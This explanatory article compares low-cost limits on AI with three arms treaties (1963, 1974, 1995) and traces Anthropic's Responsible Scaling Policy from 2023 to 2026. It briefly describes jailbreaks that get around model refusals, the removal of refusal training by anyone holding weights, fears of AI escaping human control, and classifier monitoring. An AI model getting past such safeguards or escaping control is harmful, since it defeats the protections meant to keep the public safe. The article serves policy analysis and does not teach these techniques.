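# Low-cost limits on AI: narrow, conditional and threshold-based restraints

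## What makes a limit cheap, and how to judge what it buys

Low-cost limits on artificial intelligence are rules and promises that restrain some AI systems while requiring the governments and companies that accept them to give up little at first. Some forbid only one use of AI. Others take effect only if a stated danger appears, or apply only above a threshold that no existing system has reached. Legislators, AI companies and campaigners have proposed limits of all these kinds since about 2023. Diplomats tried the same kinds of limits on weapons for much of the twentieth century.

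People look for low-cost limits because few will accept limits that require large sacrifices. Many AI researchers fear that future systems could help terrorists build biological weapons or could escape human control. Much of the worry concerns *superintelligence* and *recursive self-improvement*. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though legislative bills define it in different ways. In recursive self-improvement, AI models help to build better AI models, which then do the same. But AI also brings its owners income and military strength, and anyone who holds back alone may fall behind.

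A *restraint* is a rule or promise not to build, train, release or use some AI system. The *cost of restraint* is whatever a party gives up by complying, in money, military advantage or delay, now or later. The *safety value* of a limit is the harm it prevents, compared with what would have happened without it. A limit *binds* when it makes someone act differently than they otherwise would. Safety value and binding both depend on what would have happened without the limit, so nobody can determine either from the text of a treaty or company policy.

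### Giving up what one can spare

Arms control provides most of the evidence that states find it easiest to give up what they do not have, do not need or can replace. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe governments as weighing a weapon's military value against its horribleness. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than chemical weapons but also confer far more power, and nuclear disarmament remains out of reach while most of the world has renounced chemical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are "not especially valuable". They add that governments may find a weapon easier to ban before their armed forces rely on it, as with nuclear arms on the seabed or military bases on the moon.

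States give up a weapon more willingly when another can replace it. The legal scholar Crootof (2015) compared attempted bans from the crossbow to the cluster bomb in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, and found that most of the failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and that nothing else could replace at the time. The Hague conferences around 1900 fit this pattern. Delegates condemned expanding bullets, which were inefficient, and the dropping of explosives from balloons, which was close to useless, but they left high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes alone. Once the aeroplane arrived, states became far less willing to ban bombardment from the air.

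The pattern may not be reliable, because it rests on a small number of cases and the scholars who sorted them already knew how each had ended. A scholar who decides how valuable a weapon was after seeing whether states gave it up can make almost any case fit. Lamberth and Scharre, for example, treat chemical weapons as the model of a weapon with little value, while Crootof counts them as an exception, since gas has proved useful in many situations and the ban on it is still among the more effective ones. Crootof also warns that every successful ban had its own mix of causes, and does not try to weigh the eight traits that successful bans seem to share.

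The record also has gaps, because weapons that nobody built leave few traces. And states have made some large sacrifices, dropping most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. So the pattern is a tendency that can help predict which proposals will attract signatures, but it is a poor reason to rule any out.

This tendency is discouraging for AI as a whole. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of coordination failures, contrasts chemical and biological weapons, which have limited military value, with AI, which armies want for intelligence and cyber operations and companies want for automation and market advantage. Lamberth and Scharre likewise think a ban on all military AI is unworkable, comparing it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", but they consider limits on particular uses possible. The evidence is even thinner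 for companies, since nearly all of it concerns governments and weapons. It is reasonable to infer from commercial incentives that companies, too, will most easily give up products they do not yet sell, but so far this is little more than an inference.

### Three ways to lower the cost

Most proposals for restraining AI concern *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. To train such a model, computers repeatedly adjust a vast set of numbers until the model does its task well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times that of the earlier GPT-2.

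Regulators like this number because they can know it early. A model's capabilities often become clear only after training, or even after release, so compute serves as a stand-in for capability. But as methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. Because of this *algorithmic progress*, a fixed number of operations corresponds to more capability over time.

The simplest way to make a limit less burdensome is to narrow it. A *narrow limit* covers one use or kind of system and leaves the rest of the technology free. Suppose a country bans companies from selling software that copies a living person's voice. Film studios and call centres can switch to invented voices and lose almost nothing. But a swindler who phoned grandparents in a grandson's voice can send them text messages instead. Germany used a similar gap in the First World War. The rules banned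 poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so the German army released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, as Lamberth and Scharre recount. A narrow limit keeps its safety value only where permitted alternatives can't do the same harm equally well.

Another way to keep a limit cheap is to make it conditional. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model shows a stated dangerous capability, stated safeguards must be in place or work must stop. The *trigger* is the observation or event that brings a conditional limit into force. For example, a company might promise to withhold any model able to shut down a city's power grid until outside testers have tried, and failed, to make it do so. While no model can do this, the company pays for little beyond some testing. Such terms can suit people who disagree about the future, as Holden Karnofsky observed in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie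 Endowment, because those who think the danger is remote expect the commitment to cost little. If they are wrong, the large cost comes when a model shows the capability. The company then has a finished product that it cannot sell, and it may have a rival that made no such promise.

A limit can also be set above anything that exists today. If ten governments banned training any model with more than a hundred times the compute of the largest one so far, no company would cancel a project that year. This is a *compute cap*, a ban on training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute. (Under a *compute trigger*, which is milder, training above the stated amount remains lawful but brings legal duties.) The cap begins to restrict companies when they have the chips and the money to exceed it. But algorithmic progress may make a feared capability achievable with less compute than the cap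 allows, before the cap has stopped anybody.

Designs can combine these devices. A *waiting period*, for example, is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. It forbids only one use of the model, and only temporarily, though it could apply from the next new model onwards.

### Cheap when agreed, or cheap when it binds

The hypothetical ban on copied voices imposes little burden, either when legislators pass it or afterwards, because substitutes exist. The promise about power grids and the cap at a hundred times today's compute impose little burden when agreed, but may impose a larger one later if the trigger occurs. A company that knows which safeguards it will need can reduce that later burden by building them in advance.

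Delay can also increase the losses from stopping. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the most visible of these losses grow as offices, armies and households come to depend on AI and as investors fund data centres on the assumption of further progress.

There is a precedent in maritime law, which once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Navies could easily accept this rule while submarines were a novelty. In the First World War, Germany at first tried to comply, but the rule broke down after Germany discovered that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A party that accepted a limit because it was easy to follow has the most reason to abandon it when it starts to matter, so a limit that becomes burdensome only later needs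 a means of enforcement that will still exist then.

### Four questions for any limit

The cost of a limit often falls on very few companies. Belfield notes that only a handful can afford frontier training, perhaps once or twice a year each, and expects complying with a compute trigger to cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. The rule would not affect start-ups. The person who agrees to a limit may also not be the one who pays for it. A minister can sign an agreement that loses a company a sale, possibly after another minister has taken over.

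A limit can take effect before training, before release, or only once users have the model, and the timing matters more for software than for most weapons. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a trained model has been deleted. A limit that first takes effect after training may therefore come too late for the most dangerous systems.

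*What stays permitted?* Crootof describes a dilemma in regulating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. If negotiators define "autonomous" very narrowly, states will sign because the definition excludes the weapons they own and plan, but they may then go on building most of what campaigners wanted to stop. If negotiators define it broadly, the states that matter will stay away. Any narrow limit on AI involves some version of this trade-off, and readers can usually learn more from the list of exceptions than from the prohibition.

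*Who decides that someone has crossed the line?* Outsiders struggle to judge what software can do. Crootof mentions conflicting reports about how much the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, could do by itself, and concludes that only the state deploying such a weapon will know. Inspection helps less than it does with missiles because a state can update its software after the inspectors leave, as Lamberth and Scharre point out. Conditional limits make the problem worse. If the company that made the promise also runs the test, the promise has no effect unless the company finds against its own product.

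### When a limit never binds

A limit that never requires anyone to change their behaviour is easy to accept but prevents nothing, even though perfect compliance with it may look like success. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) examines this problem in treaties. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements, with hardly any punishment for those that do not, and had inferred that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues responded with the example of a school orchestra that still plays with few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut by three quarters, but only because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn. They argue that states likewise choose their treaties, and that most treaties require only modest departures from what the parties would have done anyway.

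Downs and colleagues use *depth of cooperation* to mean how far an agreement moves states from what they would otherwise have done, which is closely related to whether a limit binds. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow. It required cuts in launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, in line with what both sides already planned. The later START agreement looks deep, since it cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues hesitate to call it deep, because the comparison is with the plans of a Soviet Union that soon ceased to exist.

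A simple model shows why agreements to small cuts are easy to sustain. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. A country that cheats gains for one period, after which its partner suspends the agreement for a while. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperation, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. In one example, the threat of a two-period suspension sustains a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A limit that requires little of each side therefore needs little enforcement. For the same reason, good compliance is little evidence of the limit's safety value or of whether a more demanding limit would hold. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is harder to avoid wherever each side would prefer to cheat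 while the other complies.

One way a low-cost limit can be useful is by binding later. That possibility has value before anyone knows whether the trigger will occur or whether companies will reach the cap, much as fire insurance has value for a house that never burns. How much value depends on how likely the limit is to bind, whether it does so before the harm, and whether the parties still honour it then.

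A limit may also build the means to enforce stricter ones. Barnett recommends several such measures and expects them to cost relatively little today: tracking where AI chips are, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing monitors that can tell training from other work, and making companies report what their models can do. These measures wouldn't stop any training run themselves, but they would let a government stop one later. Barnett wants them early because nobody can tell in advance when restraint will become impossible. This argument doesn't support a distant cap or a conditional promise without such measures, because nobody could tell whether anyone had crossed the limit when it took effect.

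## Three earlier treaties: atmospheric tests, large nuclear tests and blinding lasers

Three arms treaties from the last century are worth comparing with current AI proposals because they are similar and their results are known. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, set a narrow limit. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground testing legal. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed underground tests up to a fixed size. A protocol of 1995 outlawed blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them in significant numbers. None of the three made its limits depend on a trigger event, so they are little help in judging if-then commitments.

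### Testing moves underground, 1963

When a nuclear bomb explodes in the open air, the wind spreads radioactive dust, or fallout, which later lands on people and crops. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 an American bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with about twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Protest against testing grew around the world. In 2001 a study by US health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

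Governments first tried to ban every nuclear test, and failed because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Some tremors would remain ambiguous, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

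The negotiators then haggled for years over the number of visits. American officials long used a figure of twenty a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They came down to seven, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, and President Kennedy would consider five or six if the other arrangements were right. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow two or three. He thought the inspectors would be spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have found out how weak the Soviet position was.

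Some of the gap arose because US Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which made inspections seem more necessary than they were. According to Burr and Montford, the work was so secret that no one found the error for years.

Tests in the air, in space and under water posed no such problem, because both sides agreed that they could already detect them without inspectors. Khrushchev had rejected a partial ban more than once, but in July 1963 he changed his mind, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days.

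The treaty still needed two-thirds of the US Senate, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, would have doomed it there. That April the Chiefs had called for tests "in all environments". The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* sets out the conditions on which they gave way. The government had to run an aggressive programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories modern, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting Soviet ones. Kennedy gave these assurances in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which helped to win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the treaty passed by 80 votes to 19. Leaving underground tests legal won the consent of the people best placed to block the treaty, but the government had to commit publicly to keep testing.

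The Arms Control Association counts 178 nuclear tests in 1962, a record. Using that year as a baseline exaggerates the treaty's effect, because both superpowers were testing heavily after a three-year pause. The mid-1950s are a fairer baseline. After 1963 the three original signatories stopped atmospheric testing. France and China refused to sign and held 73 atmospheric tests between them by 1980, about four a year. The average radiation dose from fallout peaked around 1963 and fell steeply afterward. But underground tests kept the world total at several dozen a year into the 1980s.

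Weapons development hardly slowed. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that without the tests held since 1963 the United States would have lacked the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles and had only systems that might have been a fraction as effective. In a passage that the Nuclear Museum quotes, the State Department conceded that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

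The treaty even became less burdensome over time. Underground testing worked so well that in 1976 President Ford relaxed the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress barred any spending on that capability. A government with a good substitute has little reason to break a limit, which probably helps explain why the three signatories never resumed atmospheric testing.

The campaign for a full ban also lost much of its force after the treaty eased public anxiety about fallout and put the explosions out of sight. The Joint Chiefs had feared a public mood like this, which they called "euphoria", because they worried that Americans would lower their guard against the Soviet Union. According to Burr and Montford, the test-ban movement revived only as the Cold War was ending. The treaty was not the only reason for the decline, since the Vietnam War also drew many activists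 away. One case cannot show whether mild limits generally weaken support for stricter ones.

The treaty removed most of the fallout, which had been the public's main fear. Many campaigners and officials had also hoped that it would slow the arms race between the superpowers, but it did not. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but far fewer did. The treaty may deserve a little of the credit, because underground tests cost more and so made a first bomb harder to develop. However, China exploded its first device in the atmosphere the year after the treaty, and a separate treaty of 1968 addressed the spread of nuclear weapons directly.

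### A line at 150 kilotons, 1974

By 1974 the Soviet Union was again pressing for a full test ban, and the United States was resisting, citing verification and the reliability of its weapons. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on a narrower ban on underground tests above a certain *yield*, or explosive force, with the figure to be chosen later. Their delegations wrote the rest of the treaty within weeks and left a blank for the number.

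The weapons establishments on both sides wanted loose limits. Timerbaev (2007), who served on the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the Soviet military and weapons ministry proposed a sliding scale permitting one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The diplomats dropped the idea because it needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and because they could hardly present a megaton test to the world as restraint. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) asked for a seismic magnitude limit of 5.8 and for terms that would let the United States keep modernising its nuclear forces.

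The final figure was negotiated at the summit. According to a former aide of Kissinger's, whose account Timerbaev wrote down ten years later, the American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that far too high and agreed on 200 with Gromyko, then reconsidered and had President Nixon propose 150. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left the room to confer and came back and accepted, while Gromyko kept insisting on 200. Timerbaev was not present, but he thinks the story is fairly reliable.

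Practical concerns also pushed the threshold down. Ifft, the former deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that tests in Nevada had begun to shake buildings in Las Vegas. Neither negotiator mentions calculating how large a test would have to be to make nuclear war more likely.

The very large explosions stopped when the limit took effect in the spring of 1976, nearly two years after the signing. Timerbaev counts 18 Soviet and seven American tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973. For 1972 to 1976, Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above that size, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons, and about a dozen American ones. The periods overlap and the sources differ, but neither side seems to have slowed down as the deadline approached.

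Neither country had much need for these explosions any more, either. Timerbaev explains that both had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* rates the limit more highly, because the limit ruled out testing new warheads in the megaton range. The two judgements are compatible, because the treaty closed off a line of development that both governments had already largely completed.

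Critics of the limit could point out that it permitted tests ten times as large as the Hiroshima bomb, which had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Many arms-control advocates saw the treaty as a diversion that would delay a full ban, while supporters of testing feared that it would lead to one. Ifft thinks both camps turned out to be partly right. Thirteen years after the signing, when the Reagan administration flatly rejected a full ban, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) were still arguing for a much lower limit in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*.

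By then the Senate had still not ratified the treaty. Peaceful nuclear explosions caused the first delay. Soviet engineers used nuclear charges to put out burning oil wells and hoped to dig canals with them. Because these charges work like weapons, exempting them would have made the limit meaningless. The negotiators covered them in a second treaty with the same 150-kiloton limit, which took until May 1976. President Carter then took office and made a full test ban his main aim.

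After that, the dispute was mostly about cheating. To estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic signal, an analyst has to know the surrounding rock. The two governments had agreed to exchange this information only after ratification, so from 1976 to 1990 they observed the limit without the data they needed to check it. American newspapers printed leaked charges of Soviet violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) used them to argue against the treaty. In earlier hearings, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), Under Secretary of State Philip Habib said he thought the evidence pointed to Soviet compliance, but that nobody could be certain about a test close to the limit.

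Many of the American estimates were too high. The hard rock at the Soviet site absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal. British seismologists allowed for this better, and after years of argument specialists accepted the lower British figures. Ifft still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons, or how often the United States did so by accident. Because nobody could predict a yield exactly, the two sides had agreed in advance to overlook one or two slight breaches a year.

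President Reagan offered to move towards further limits once the two countries had solved the verification problem. In 1988 each of them measured an explosion at the other's test site. They put a cable in a hole beside the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which depended on the yield. The Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to none in September 1990. The Soviet Union stopped testing within about a year and the United States in 1992, so the new system checked only two tests, both American.

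The treaty's safety value was modest. Large underground tests had several times leaked radioactive material across borders, and a cap on size reduced that risk. The cap also ruled out a return to megaton-range tests. Campaigners feared an endless arms race, and the treaty let it continue with tests of up to 150 kilotons. The treaty's most original product was a set of inspection methods, but they came too late to be of much use in checking compliance with the limit.

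### A weapon banned on the eve of production, 1995

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the early 1990s several were also working on lasers that could destroy eyesight. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported from army documents that the American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) fitted on a rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. In spring 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair as a way to injure enemy soldiers' eyes.

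Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against blinding lasers for years, but at first they had little success because most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck (1996), a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the negotiations, describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* how governments began to take the weapons seriously when products started coming onto the market. In January 1995 the United States was the only government to oppose a ban outright. It reversed its position on 1 September, three weeks before the Vienna conference that adopted one.

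The reversal was easier because the Pentagon expected to lose little. In *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Arkin (1995) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this general kind without fully fielding one. After many interviews with people in the American programmes, Human Rights Watch judged that such weapons would add only marginally to what armies could already do.

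The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to "cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", even if blinding is only one of their functions. Almost every word of this leaves something out:

- Range-finders, target designators and other military lasers stay lawful, even when they blind someone by accident.
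- So do lasers aimed at optical equipment. "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, and so excludes a soldier looking through binoculars.
- Lasers that dazzle for a moment are allowed, and American troops later used them in Iraq.
- States may still develop, make and store the forbidden weapons. Ten governments wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

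Lasers powerful enough to burn a person to death also remain legal under the ordinary laws of war. A contributor to Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* cited this oddity to question the whole ban on blinding lasers.

The most serious gap concerned lasers aimed at binoculars. A laser does not damage the lenses, which concentrate the beam onto the retina of whoever is looking through them. Doswald-Beck argued that the exemption could not excuse deliberately blinding someone this way, since nobody could call it incidental. Other campaigners thought the clause nearly undid the protocol.

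The Pentagon went further than the text required. The Army had always described the LCMS as a weapon against optics, which the exemption arguably covered, but the government cancelled it in October 1995, only weeks after awarding a production contract in a programme worth between $250 million and $275 million. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser too, and in 1996 Doswald-Beck knew of no other programme still under way. The protocol came into force in July 1998. It was the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle, according to a Red Cross statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

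The protocol on blinding lasers has held well, though perhaps not perfectly. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated it. Ukraine's border service has since alleged seven cases of blinding by Russian-led forces from 2014 onwards, according to *Blinding weapons* (2018), a page on a laser-safety website. In the latest case, the injured guard had been looking through binoculars. RSIS's *China's Laser Weapons* (2018) describes another incident, in which lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti dazzled an American aircrew and caused minor eye injuries, which the protocol does not cover.

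Campaigners feared mass blinding, and the Red Cross warned that a weapon as cheap as an ordinary rifle would soon reach terrorists and repressive governments. Nothing of the kind has happened. The harm they feared was avoided, but it is unclear how much credit the protocol deserves, because armies that saw little use for the weapon might have dropped it anyway. Even Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which holds the ban up as a model, says only that the stigma the ban created may have contributed. The LCMS is the best evidence that the campaign changed anything, because the Army had been planning to buy about 2,500 of them.

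### What differs for AI

*Precedent for Preemption* proposed the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the two weapons have almost nothing in common. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up with blinding lasers, and they had other ways to do the same job. Autonomous weapons are already in use, can act faster than any human, and have effects that are hard to predict. Crootof listed twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed and found that only one, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had argued that the revolutionary nature of these weapons makes a ban more urgent. That may be true, but it doesn't make governments more willing to accept one. General-purpose AI fits the laser precedent even less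 well, because its owners already earn money from it.

The 1963 treaty worked because fallout was a by-product of testing. Governments could move their tests underground, keep nearly everything they wanted from them and stop contaminating the air. Some harms from AI are also by-products. A company can, for example, keep a chatbot away from children without giving up the model behind it. But when people fear that a model could help design a pathogen or escape human control, the danger is the ability itself. Moving the work elsewhere or renaming it does not reduce that danger.

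A fixed limit on training compute also becomes looser over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers train more capable models with the same compute. By contrast, the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests allowed the same explosive energy in 1990 as in 1974, although weapons designers found much to improve within it.

The largest difference between these treaties and limits on AI is how easily outsiders can detect a violation. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect, and one underground sends tremors to seismographs thousands of kilometres away. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade arguing over whether some Soviet tests had exceeded the permitted size. A training run sends out no comparable signal. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the chips inside are computing. Using a finished model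 may leave less evidence than using a blinding laser, which causes an injury that a doctor can examine.

The 1963 negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check them, and the 1995 negotiators left out laser production for much the same reason. Negotiators who took the same approach to AI would regulate what users can see a model do, but not the training or internal use of models inside a developer's own data centres. To cover those as well, they would first need detection tools comparable to the seismograph, such as the chip tracking and training monitors that Barnett recommends.

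## Anthropic's if-then policy from 2023 to 2026

None of the three treaties depended on a trigger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest record of a conditional promise about AI. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of if-then commitments from any AI company. Over the next three years it put one demanding set of safeguards in place, withdrew its promise to pause, and then announced that it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

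### The logic of a tripwire

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the if-then idea in 2023 and explained it a year later in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model reaches the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays release, and if necessary further development, until they are. Karnofsky wanted companies to prepare for catastrophes without slowing the technology unnecessarily. He thought the best models of 2024 probably could not yet enable many more people to carry out a devastating attack, so holding them all back would have sacrificed a lot to prevent little harm. A tripwire does not restrict such models. It also helps companies plan, since a developer that expects a dangerous capability in two years knows when its security team has to be ready.

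His main example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice from it. It must also protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model, and should probably stop training once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

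Neither safeguard is easy. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find *jailbreaks*, patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six tripwires covering chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. He reserved tripwires for dangers that are hard to guard against, because he thought developers should take a cheap precaution now if it is enough. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, since banks would notice early cases and improve their defences before losses reached those levels.

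All of this depends on knowing when a model has reached the tripwire. Ideally, researchers would ask ordinary people with basic equipment and the model to build a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Companies mostly asked their models questions about biology and chemistry instead. A model that fails an easy test is clearly far from the danger, but passing doesn't show how close it is. Karnofsky warned that easy tests would stop being informative as models improved. He wanted companies to prepare *limit evals*, the hardest tests they could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. He thought developers should assume that a model that did well on these tests might well be dangerous.

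### The promise and its footnote

Anthropic modelled its policy on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards that Anthropic would need once a model reached a stated capability. ASL-3 applied to models that could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, with biological weapons as the first concern. It required strong defences against misuse and enough security that anyone without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need.

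Anthropic called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model's capabilities were about to exceed what its safeguards could handle, the company would stop training or deploying it.

When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that the promise to pause would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy the promise. It had also planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. When it made the promise, it already suspected that no company could meet the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time models reached them. Anthropic was therefore partly counting on others to act too when it promised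 to pause.

The policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. An ordinary commercial race could meet this much weaker condition. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers continued to think the promise was unconditional.

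Anthropic loosened smaller requirements as well. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to a few lapses in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and one set was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin, which it said nobody could yet calculate with confidence. In March 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic had sensible reasons for most of these changes, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree to them.

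### ASL-3 takes effect, 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It was not certain that any model had crossed the threshold, and acted as a precaution.

The main defence is a set of *classifiers*, AI systems that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's earlier published plans also included slower monitoring to look for anything the classifiers missed and a rapid-response procedure to close new jailbreaks. Vetted users with a legitimate need could get an exemption. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access.

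In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Earlier versions of the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it had to meet it, so some suspicion is reasonable.

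Anthropic says it was able to introduce ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, which is roughly what supporters of if-then commitments had predicted. It also says the policy made it develop better classifiers. If so, the policy changed what the company did, but the only evidence is Anthropic's own account, and it might have built something similar anyway to avoid a scandal. Still, a safety team plausibly gets more done when a product cannot launch without its work.

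OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have published such frameworks. Some companies also introduced classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish similar frameworks. This influence is probably the policy's largest achievement, because safeguards on Claude do little good if a terrorist can use another company's model instead.

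### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons.

The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, similar to the limit evals that Karnofsky had proposed. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own products when in doubt, but it could hardly persuade a rival or a government to make sacrifices on the same evidence.

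Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped dangerous capabilities would prompt them to act, but by early 2026 policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little support in the US federal government.

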